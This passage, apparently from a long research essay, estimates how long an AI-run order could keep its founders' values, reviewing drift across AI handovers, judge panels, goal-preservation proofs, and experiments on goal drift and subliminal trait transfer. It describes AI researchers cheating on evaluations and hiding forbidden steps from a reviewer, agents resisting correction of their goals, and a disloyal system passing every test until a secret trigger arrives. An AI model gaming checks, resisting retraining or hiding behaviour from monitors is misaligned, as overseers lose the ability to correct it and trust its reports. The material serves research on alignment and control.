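Rulers could instead have fewer handovers. With q at 1 in 10,000, an order would have an even chance of lasting a million years if it replaced its systems only about once every 145 years. It could also stop replacing them altogether. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that founders might accept an AI system that only mostly shared their values, provided that system never had to make another imperfect handover. Relying on human generations would mean about 40,000 imperfect handovers in a million years.

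The formula treats the risk at each handover as independent. If the 1 in 10,000 were instead the chance that the method of transferring goals is unsound, and a sound method never failed, the values would have a 99.99% chance of surviving any number of handovers.

Drift can also be gradual, in steps that might each be too small for anyone to notice. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *On Value Drift* (2018) that values have drifted throughout history in what looks like a random walk, with no obvious limit on how far they can go. In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. If each handover moved an order's values one unit in a random direction, 100,000 handovers would typically leave them about 316 units from where they began. The distance would be 100,000 units if every step went the same way, perhaps because engineers always preferred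 slightly more ambitious systems.

Based on the arguments in *AGI and Lock-in*, an AI-run order could do more to limit drift than remove generational turnover and disruptive new technology. It could also compare each new system with the stored original as well as with its immediate predecessor. Small changes could then not add up unnoticed, because every successor would face the same standard as the first. No human society has been able to keep its founders alive to check later rulers. The check works only if the original can understand a far more experienced successor well enough to recognise a change in its goals.

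### Safeguards and what they cost

Finnveden and colleagues propose several ways for an institution to keep its values even if individual AI systems sometimes change theirs. One is to restart systems often from a thoroughly tested state. Another, as in MacAskill's example, is to consult a fresh copy of the original system on important or unfamiliar decisions.

A fresh copy would know nothing about what had happened since its creation. After 100,000 years, it might need so much explanation that the explanation changed its values, and whoever wrote the briefing could steer its answer. The proposal is to brief several copies differently, present the evidence to each in a different order, and let them advise on how to brief the others. If the answer depends on the order of the evidence, something has probably gone wrong. This method would probably remove much of the arbitrariness, but perhaps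 not all.

AI systems doing work that needs long experience, such as engineering research, cannot restart from scratch every day. Copies with less exposure to the subject could supervise these researchers and approve each new design. A supervisor might not be able to judge every idea but could still block a catastrophic one. Tools for reading a system's internal computations might even reveal that its goals had changed without exposing the supervisor to the argument that changed them. This supervision would slow research, add a large computing bill, and limit how far any system could surpass its supervisors.

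Testing can also miss a disloyal system, which could wait for a signal that its testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody has factorised. It would pass every test and misbehave only when the signal arrived. Supervisors could watch the system more closely when such an input appeared, if they recognised it in time.

These methods also raise a moral concern. The paper acknowledges that constant resetting and some of the tests would be seriously wrong if done to human minds. AI systems might also have interests that matter, though the same treatment might not harm a very different kind of mind.

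Majority voting deals with mistakes that strike at random. Suppose five judges independently consider whether a proposed change is faithful to the founders' values, and each is wrong 1% of the time. A wrong majority needs at least three mistaken judges, which has a probability of

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a common-cause failure, such as a flaw in their shared training that misleads all five. The chance of a wrong verdict can then never fall below 1 in 1,000. With nine judges, independent mistakes would produce a wrong majority only about once in 80 million votes, but the floor would remain at 1 in 1,000.

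If the order held one such vote every decade, and a single wrong verdict would end its values, independent errors alone would give those values about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. With the common-cause failure included, they would last about 10,000 years on average. A wrong verdict would do less harm if a later vote could reverse it, so votes on changing the judges, the stored original or the voting rules matter most.

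Wei Dai, another reader on the forum, gave an example of such a shared flaw when discussing the paper by Finnveden and colleagues. A civilisation is committed to producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new design would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. But the argument exploits a weakness in reasoning that the civilisation's AI systems widely share, so they could vote unanimously for the design even though it produces something other than happiness.

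The most drastic safeguard is to stop the inquiry that might lead to such arguments. An institution could ban philosophy, or go further and also halt technological and social change so that its AI systems rarely encountered anything new. Even an incoherent set of values might then survive, because nobody would examine it. But a civilisation that halted technological development too early might never be able to leave the Earth before the Sun made it uninhabitable.

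Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter to catch every argument that exploits a flaw in the filter's own reasoning. He also argued that new technology raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely, so a civilisation might not be able to ban philosophy while pursuing technology. Finnveden replied that a very conservative civilisation could give most of its AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and allow none to do anything resembling ethics, though he said this seemed like a bad idea. Dai added that if the only workable method sacrificed 99% of the future's potential value, that loss would matter more than whether lock-in was feasible. The loss also matters for estimating how long an order would last, because it affects how many rulers would choose the safest version.

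### Theories of goal preservation

The safeguards would have less drift to prevent if AI systems protected their own goals. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to do so, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions still pursue it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves one version of this claim, for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement.

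Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. Their example is an AI system rewarded for winning at chess. It finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, with one that always gives the maximum score. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the change.

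A "hedonistic" agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then, so it makes the change and stops caring about chess. An "ignorant" agent fails to take into account that the change would affect its later behaviour. It is indifferent between changing and not changing, and may ruin its goals by accident. A "realistic" agent predicts what its modified self would do and scores the result by its present goal:

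V = E[u₀(1) + γu₀(2) + γ²u₀(3) + ...]

Here E is the expected value, u₀(k) is the score the present utility function gives events at step k, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The realistic agent predicts that its modified self would play worse chess, so it does not change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good, judged by its original utility function.

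The proof assumes that the agent always finds the best action and knows which of its actions would modify it. The proof also implies that if the designers made a mistake in the original goal, the agent would resist their attempts to correct it. If they built it to learn its values over time, it might switch off the learning. A ruler who wanted permanence might welcome this resistance, but it would also preserve the ruler's mistakes.

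Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect. If it optimises perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function or model of the world, its losses stay within a fixed limit. If it sometimes chooses actions that fall short of the best by up to a small amount ε, the worst-case loss after t steps is, up to a constant factor,

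min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

This loss grows exponentially until it reaches the maximum possible. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the agent can earn up to 1 point per step, its future rewards are worth at most 100 points. Losing all 100 points about 917 steps from now counts as a loss of only 0.01 points to the agent today. An agent that overlooks losses of 0.01 points could therefore accept a modification that eventually destroys everything it was meant to achieve.

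This is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that real agents would do so badly. The deterioration is slower when γ is closer to 1, so an agent built to care about the distant future would be safer. The analysis also leaves out human operators, or anyone else, who could correct the agent through supervision and resets. The result is therefore evidence against relying on an AI system to preserve its own goals, but much weaker evidence against relying on an institution that checks its systems from outside.

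An AI system that hands over to a successor needs a reason to trust it. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the same goals repeat down the line like tiles on a floor. Suppose each agent acts only when it can prove that an action is safe. Before building a successor that works the same way, it must prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that a consistent proof system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

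The agent could still approve a successor that used a weaker system of proof. But if every generation had to use a weaker system than the one before, the line would eventually reach an agent that could not approve any successor. The problem arises because the agents demand proof. An institution could instead accept strong evidence that a successor was safe, as most engineering does. Each handover would then carry a small chance of error, and the risk would again accumulate over repeated handovers.

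### Changes that rulers choose

Apart from value drift, rulers might reconsider their values for reasons they would accept as good. Either change would end the original lock-in, but a safeguard against one would not necessarily prevent the other. For instance, a government could revive a perfect copy of its founder after 10,000 years and explain what had happened, and the founder could conclude that the whole constitution was a mistake.

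Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could be stable against everything except a few sources of change that it approves of, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Suppose a council reviews the constitution once a century and has a 1% chance of abandoning its central values at each review. The chance of abandonment is then about 1 in 10,000 per year, and the values have an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. Perfect copying and perfectly loyal AI systems would not reduce this rate.

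The rate might fall as the council settled its doubts. If the council had a 10% chance of abandoning the values in the first century, and that chance halved every century afterward, the values would have about an 81% chance of lasting as long as the council did. A lock-in could therefore be permanent even if the council often changed its mind soon after it began. But a discovery in science or philosophy could reopen questions that had seemed settled for millennia.

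Different orders might converge on the same conclusions if moral realism is true, meaning that moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on anyone's opinion. They might also converge if agents in distant parts of the universe have reason to cooperate because their decisions are correlated, an idea known as evidential cooperation in large worlds. In either case, Finnveden and colleagues accept that their claim about preserving many different values would hold only for institutions that refused to pursue certain questions.

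Nobody has a good way to estimate a yearly rate of moral convergence. It might happen within a few centuries of serious reflection or never. It also depends on the rulers. A government that valued getting ethics right would probably keep the inquiry open, but one that wanted its founders' opinions to last could close it. Closing it would avoid convergence, but the government might never discover that its founders would have changed their minds.

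### A low and a high rate

The following rates are illustrations and cover only unwanted drift. They leave out deliberate revision, since that depends on what the rulers want.

| Assumption | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|
| How the AI systems change | Research stops, and the order keeps returning to the stored original | A new generation takes over every decade and keeps learning |
| Serious opportunities for drift | One every thousand years | One every decade |
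| Chance of losing the values each time | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Yearly rate | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of lasting a million years | 99.9% | Effectively 0 |

The high rate uses the common-cause floor from the voting example and assumes that each failure is irreversible. The low rate assumes that designers have found almost every shared flaw and that a stagnant society meets very few situations its founders did not foresee. Even the low rate is about 2,000 times the rate from Finnveden's storage estimate, so copying errors would add almost nothing to either rate.

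Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift that it wanted to. Someone who agreed might give the low rate a 60% probability and the high rate 40%. The values would then have about a 60% chance of lasting a million years and about a 22% chance of lasting a billion. These figures depend heavily on the 60% probability given to the low rate. Experiments on current AI systems can inform that probability only indirectly, because none of those systems has had to keep its goals for even a century.

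## What experiments on current AI systems show about drift

Nobody has tracked whether an AI system keeps its goals for even a few years. Researchers have looked for drift in language models only over a few dozen steps of one task or up to twenty rounds of retraining.

Developers already use AI systems to help build later ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Anthropic measured this itself, and people supervise the work.

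### Drift within one long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had standing instructions to pursue one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it read news stories and emails that favoured a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly told it to change. The researchers compared its investments with those it made without this pressure. If a model put 80% of its available money into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

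Each test ran 20 times on four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. All four drifted to some extent. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply asked for maximum profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when they asked for minimum emissions. Telling the models to ignore every other objective reduced drift significantly in all cases. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

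Newer models resist this pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the test with models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found almost no drift except in GPT-4o mini. They then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps, and gave them its full record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal.

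In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps and then ran for ten more, when it should have returned to its main goal. Of the models that took over from it, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within another ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Testing whether models follow their standing instructions when a user contradicts them would not have predicted these results, since Qwen3-235B came third on that test but drifted in several of the others.

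These results point to a risk in the proposal to brief a fresh copy of an order's original AI system before important decisions, because a sound model can adopt a drifted predecessor's course just by reading its record. But this kind of drift exists only in the text the model reads, so a restart without that text would remove it. The influence of an inherited record also varies with the task, and it depended heavily on the setting when Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room.

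### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Restarting a model does not remove drift that came from its training. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues described how a trait can pass to a new model through training data in which a supervisor could not see it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal, while a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait did not.

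The effect can be very large. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports an experiment in which a student based on Qwen2.5-7B chose the cat in 91.1% of its answers after training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored cats. The figure was 3.1% for the original model and 2.9% for the control.

Subliminal learning is also uneven. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and almost none in the French model Ministral. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals. One Qwen student mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. Some students became less likely to name the animal their teacher preferred. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish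 a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so a supervisor inspecting the data would probably have found nothing wrong.

Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student having started as copies of the same model. Under certain conditions, training such a student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves its weights towards the teacher's, which can give it the teacher's trait. The researchers' attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) likewise found no transfer between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction. After training on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher, a Qwen student named the cat 1.2% of the time, slightly less than the 2.0% before training.

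More recent work shows that a shared starting point strengthens the effect but is not essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small models on number sequences. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median increase among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students exceeded every control student, and the median increase was 0.8 points. But when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings.

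The training method matters too. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect when they trained a small add-on to the model, a technique called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues did find it after training the whole of a much smaller model. The student's standing instructions also made a large difference. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the instructions used in its training, but 12.9% without them.

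For a locked-in order, the main concern is common-cause failure. Building all its judges from one stored original would make this kind of transfer more likely. If one judge developed a flaw and then wrote training data for the others, the flaw could spread to them without appearing in the data, and a majority vote would no longer catch it. Building the judges from different models would reduce this risk but might not eliminate it, and the models might also interpret the founders' values differently. The experiments show how a flaw could spread, but they do not measure how often a panel of judges would fail together.

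### What happens over many handovers

Most of this research covers a single step from teacher to student. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten steps. Each new model was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B that was trained only on number sequences from the model before it. In three such lineages, the first teachers mentioned owls in every test answer. Their first students did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation did so in 21.1%. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

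The researchers also measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's in the direction typical of the owl-loving teachers. The tenth generation still had about 58% of the teachers' shift. Without the standing instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but the internal shift was still detectable for every question. Adding these models' own shift to the original model made it mention owls in about 19% of answers, even without the instructions. A supervisor who tested only behaviour, and only without the instructions, would have concluded that the trait had gone.

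Ten generations are too few to show where the decline ends. The internal measurements closely follow a power law, so each doubling of the number of generations removes about 7% of what remains of the trait. But Vo and colleagues cannot rule out either that the trait eventually disappears or that it settles at a lasting level. The table extends their result in three ways. If an order replaced its AI systems once a decade, 100,000 handovers would take a million years.

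| Assumption after generation 10 | Generation 10 (measured) | Generation 100 | Generation 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power law continues | 58% | 45% | 21% |
| Each handover removes 1.5% of what remains | 58% | 15% | Effectively 0 |
| The decline stops at 50% | 58% | 50% | 50% |

The 45% figure is a published projection, and the other figures for later generations are illustrative. The 1.5% loss matches the average between generations five and ten.

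Whether persistence is good or bad for an order depends on what the trait represents. If it represents a hidden flaw, persistence is bad, because the flaw survived ten restarts that cleared the old model's weights but not what its data passed on. The fading is the problem if the trait represents the founders' values. But a sensible government would not pass on its constitution through lists of random numbers, so the speed of fading is weak evidence about a deliberate handover. The researchers also chose two of the three lineages because their teachers produced plenty of usable data. In another lineage, the teacher produced very little and the trait disappeared.

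Resetting to the original model before each round of training does seem to stop traits from growing. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as flattery, superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, then repeatedly trained new models on text that openly showed the trait. With these resets, the traits mostly stayed level or faded, in some runs for 20 rounds. In one set of 270 trials, a trait grew in only 12.

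However, traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. Restarting from the original model each round mostly prevented this. Trait growth usually made the models' writing less coherent, which might help a supervisor notice the drift, but coherence fell less in the runs that continued from the previous model, where growth was most common.

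Small differences in training could also reverse the outcome. In one experiment, a trait grew when the first model learned from 24 examples, but faded almost to nothing by the sixth round when the first model learned from 26. Inferring an order's rate of drift from a few runs with one set of training choices would therefore be risky.

Comparing developers' successive releases is more realistic but less controlled. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) measured values across generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama models and found that the values shifted and became more tightly clustered. But developers changed the models' size, data and training between generations, so the shifts combine any unwanted drift with changes the developers intended.

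### Correcting a successor

An order could tolerate more drift if it could find and reverse that drift. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI systems can make such repairs. They chose ten known faults, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with users' false beliefs. For each fault, five automated researchers based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier work, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt.

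For all ten faults, the leading method improved the model's score on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven faults for which human researchers submitted ideas, the best AI method beat the best human one, though the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results. Several tests were necessary because methods aimed at only one test did not generalise.

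In a second experiment, which came closer to a handover, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an audit covering the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. So a somewhat weaker system can correct a stronger one when people have already defined the faults. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

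Monitoring found that the AI researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a lucky score, but in some they tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. None of the detected cheating produced a method that the paper reports as a success. However, the reviewer that approved the code was also based on Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have shared the researchers' blind spots. The true rate could be higher, and a more determined system might hide its cheating better.

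Correction is harder when nobody knows what to look for, because there is no test to improve on. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for identifying and blocking a trait passed through unrelated data, even when the trait isn't known in advance. The experiments used only one model, and the method assumes that the trait appears consistently across tasks. A successor that misbehaved only after a secret signal would break that assumption.

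Evidence also suggests that models may act to keep their existing values during retraining. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. If both tendencies continued, a successor's mistaken values might become harder for an order to notice and remove.

### From short experiments to a yearly rate

There were far too few handovers to establish a low rate of failure. Even if all 30 in the three owl lineages had preserved the trait perfectly, and each was an independent trial, the chance of failure could still be as high as about 9.5% per handover at 95% confidence. At that rate, an order that replaced its systems every decade would have an even chance of losing its values within about 70 years, compared with a million years at a rate of 7 in a million per handover.

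The tested models differ from an AI-run order in ways that could make the measured drift either too high or too low, and more runs of the same kind would not fix this. Nobody built these models for stability. They had no panel of judges and no stored founder to compare them with, so an order with both might drift much less. But most of the experiments were short and used simple traits, and they could not include faults that take centuries to appear, so an order might also drift more than they suggest.

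The results still help in choosing between the low and high illustrative rates of drift, one in a billion and one in 10,000 per year. The low rate requires designers to find almost every shared flaw. Hidden transfer between related models makes that less plausible, while the success of resets and targeted retraining makes it somewhat more plausible. Someone who had given the low rate a 60% probability would have little reason to change that probability much.

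A more informative experiment would let each AI system train and approve its successor through hundreds of handovers. Some lineages would restart from the stored original each time, and others would keep learning. Researchers would vary the standing instructions and compare each successor's behaviour and internal activity with those of the first system and of its immediate predecessor. They could also plant a fault in some lineages to see whether later systems removed it, left it in place or made it worse.

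If 1,000 independent lineages each completed 100 handovers without losing the original values, the chance of failure per handover would probably be below about 3 in 100,000. With one handover per decade, an order would then have at least an even chance of keeping its values for about 230,000 years, assuming real handovers carried no risks that the experiment left out.

Researchers should also measure how often judges make the same mistake. They could give thousands of proposed changes to two panels, one with five judges built from the same original model and one with five built from different models, then count the cases that each panel unanimously got wrong. If the mixed panel made far fewer unanimous mistakes, an order could reduce its risk by using different models as judges. If both panels failed on the same cases, the order would need another safeguard, such as a delay that let later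 judges reverse the decision.

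## Estimating the return of rivals

Even if every AI system in a locked-in order kept its original goals, the order could still lose power to a rival with different goals. The rival might emerge under its rule, break away from it, or take over the systems it uses to govern. If several powers share the world from the start, one might conquer or slowly outgrow the others.

### Why a dominant institution might never face a rival

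Finnveden and colleagues argue that nobody on Earth could overthrow a dominant institution staffed by loyal AI systems. Such an institution would not depend on its opponents' work, so its main task would be to watch for plots.

At the extreme, it could assign one AI guard to every person. In 2022, a machine with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, guarding eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade. Two decades at the slowest rate would cut the annual cost to about $19 trillion, and one decade at the fastest would cut it to about $2 trillion.

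Finnveden and colleagues think that much less surveillance would probably be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up an institution of similar strength, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It would have little need to censor ideas, because people without power could not act on them. MacAskill suggests in a Forethought essay that a dictatorship might not need to watch its citizens at all if it could design them to support it.

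The guards would sometimes make mistakes, but Finnveden and colleagues argue that a serious plot would take many suspicious steps and that the institution would learn from each mistake it noticed. Suppose a plot takes ten steps and the guards miss each step 10% of the time. If the misses are independent, one plot in 10 billion goes unnoticed, so with a thousand plots a year, one would succeed about every 10 million years. But if one plotter in a million found a blind spot that hid all ten steps, a plot would succeed about every thousand years. The institution's safety therefore depends much more on how rare such blind spots are than on how alert the guards usually are.

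Guards might also fail to understand what a more capable AI system was doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI better than its own.

This argument applies only after an institution has gained uncontested dominance. A government with 60% of the world's military power could not put guards in its rivals' laboratories, and those rivals could build loyal AI systems too.

### How one power could become several

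The rulers or their enforcers might split. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. The copies would share an aim if they all wanted communism, but if each wanted to be in charge, Stalin would have created thousands of rivals as ruthless as himself.

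AI systems built to enforce a constitution would have less reason to fight one another, because the constitution would not favour any particular copy. But they could still end up on opposite sides if the people commanding them fell out. Suppose the constitution requires the army to obey a council of seven, and the council splits into two groups that each claim to be the lawful government. Half the army might then obey one group and half the other, even if every machine were loyal. To prevent this, the founders would have to decide in advance whose orders count in every such dispute.

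An obedient army also makes its command system worth stealing. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Taking over a human army requires persuading thousands of people, whereas taking over an AI army might require only the right passwords, or control over how engineers train its next generation. A successful usurper would also gain the surveillance system, so the world would still have one dominant power, though possibly one with different values.

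Building the machines to obey a constitution instead of a person would make stolen passwords less useful. But somebody would still need authority to repair the machines and amend the constitution, and a usurper could seek that authority instead. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could prevent revolutions and still let people change the system by voting. Anyone who could rig the vote could then change the system without a revolution. A system that allowed no amendments would prevent this, but nobody could correct its founders' mistakes.

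A new technology might remove the institution's lead. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that any invention could do this, but they make an exception for an institution that relies on a less capable kind of AI because that AI's goals are more stable. Such an institution could not adopt better AI without giving up that stability, so it would have to stop anyone else from developing it.

A hidden rival could grow quickly if it had factories that could copy themselves. A chapter on nanotechnology in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, describes such factories, which would build products atom by atom, and speculates that manufacturing capacity could double in as little as a few days. At three days per doubling, a group that started with a millionth of the institution's capacity would match it after 20 doublings, or two months. But the chapter also estimates that each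 kilogram of product would take about 200 kilowatt-hours of energy. A million tonnes of equipment would take 200 billion kilowatt-hours, and an institution that monitored energy use would probably notice the rival long before it had built that much.

Secession would be difficult on Earth if a province's police and soldiers were AI systems loyal to the centre. A province could leave if the constitution allowed it, or after some other failure, such as a split among the rulers or the capture of a regional command. Treating secession as an entirely separate risk would therefore count some of those failures twice. Secession might be easier for settlements around other stars, where orders from the centre would take years to arrive.

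Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about the institution's defences is cybersecurity. A hack might cause worldwide problems in a highly centralised world that it could not cause in a decentralised one. The institution could restore its systems from stored copies, so a rival would have to seize power before it did. If a worldwide failure happened once every 10,000 years on average, and a rival exploited one in ten, the yearly risk would be 1 in 100,000.

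Using several different software systems would help only if the institution could survive the loss of one. Suppose each system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given year, and the institution replaces its single system with three independent ones. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 1 in a trillion. If two working systems can always restore the third, the institution is much safer than before. But if losing any one of them lets a rival seize a third of the army, the yearly risk triples to about 3 in 10,000.

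### What ended totalitarian regimes

The economist Bryan Caplan, in another chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, thinks the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, who faced no serious opposition at home once Hitler was dictator. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes changed because their successors did not want to continue as before. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands.

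Caplan rejects the idea that these systems changed because they had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In his view, the new leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in other countries were richer and happier. Senior officials were especially likely to see this firsthand.

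A regime could protect future leaders from such comparisons by cutting off contact with foreigners, but it would then miss foreign ideas and fall behind. Japan faced a version of this problem. Finnveden and colleagues describe how it almost completely suppressed guns while isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism would be much more stable under a world government. Its leaders would have no richer neighbours to envy, and it could stagnate without risking conquest. It could even avoid all change, a rule that is easier to apply correctly than avoiding only dangerous changes.

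Caplan's evidence is thin, as he acknowledges. He counts the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments as basically one observation because they were so closely connected. His explanation also applies mainly to totalitarian regimes, which try to remake human nature. Ordinary authoritarian governments have lasted better, and many can let their citizens see the outside world without much risk.

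He quotes Orwell's *1984*, which lists four ways for a ruling group to fall: conquest from outside, mass revolt, a discontented middle class, and a loss of confidence among the rulers. A world government run by loyal AI systems would have little to fear from the first three, but its rulers could still lose confidence, even if they never aged. Even without living examples of a better society, they could learn about one from historical records and AI advisers. The risk would then depend on whether the rulers, or the AI systems ruling in their place, were willing to reconsider.

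Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would have made these regimes last longer, because secret sceptics inside the party were a greater danger than dissidents outside it. He worries more about technologies that could identify such sceptics or keep a committed leader alive. This suggests that an AI-run order would gain more from loyal officials than from assigning a guard to every citizen. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Caplan thinks officials' fear of sharing bad news made such mistakes worse. Loyal AI officials might report bad news more readily than Stalin's did.

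In a 2008 post on the economics website Econlib, Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. This figure combines the chance that such a government emerges with the chance that it lasts, so it does not imply a particular yearly rate of ending. If the chance of one emerging were 20%, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 25%, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1 in 700 per year. If the chance of one emerging were 6%, the rate would be about 1 in 5,500 per year.

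### Orders with several powers

A locked-in order could include several countries from the start. Caplan discusses Orwell's picture of three totalitarian states that fight one another forever. Each state only has to keep up with two other stagnant societies, and foreign enemies help its leaders maintain enthusiasm at home. Caplan thinks secession would be the greater danger to such a world, since each new country might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

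Countries could also bind themselves with a treaty that AI systems enforce. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that governments with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise and give them enough military power to enforce it. Normally a country can break a promise to cooperate when it becomes stronger, but under this treaty the AI systems it would need to do so would not help.

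MacAskill explains that both sides would have to verify that all their military and police AI systems obeyed the treaty. He thinks this will be possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI system's goals from its weights. But inspectors can read only the weights they are shown. A country with a secret data centre could build an AI army that was not designed to obey the treaty, and so could a third country that had never signed it. The treaty might also fail to cover weapons its drafters had not foreseen. If the jointly built enforcers were powerful enough to prevent all this, they would themselves be a dominant institution, and anyone who captured them could control every country that had signed.

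Timing affects whether countries would agree to such a treaty. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who do not know which of them will become more powerful. Both have reason to promise to treat the other with respect, but that reason disappears once one is clearly ahead. Christiano worries that competition could decide the outcome while the two are still talking. If AI lets one country pull ahead within a few years, countries could have equally little time to sign a balanced treaty.

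Several powers might also coexist because none could conquer the others. Defence dominance means that holding territory is much easier than taking it, so even a weak country can resist a strong one. MacAskill points out that past periods of it were temporary. Castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. He thinks advanced technology might make defence dominance more extreme and lasting, particularly among star systems.

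Whether defence could dominate on Earth is less clear. Countries share an atmosphere, and missiles can cross the distances between them in minutes. Nuclear weapons discourage attack by threatening retaliation, but they do not make cities hard to destroy. A government with impregnable borders could still lose control if an enemy hacked its AI systems. To dominate, defence would therefore have to be cheaper than attack in software and biology as well as on the battlefield.

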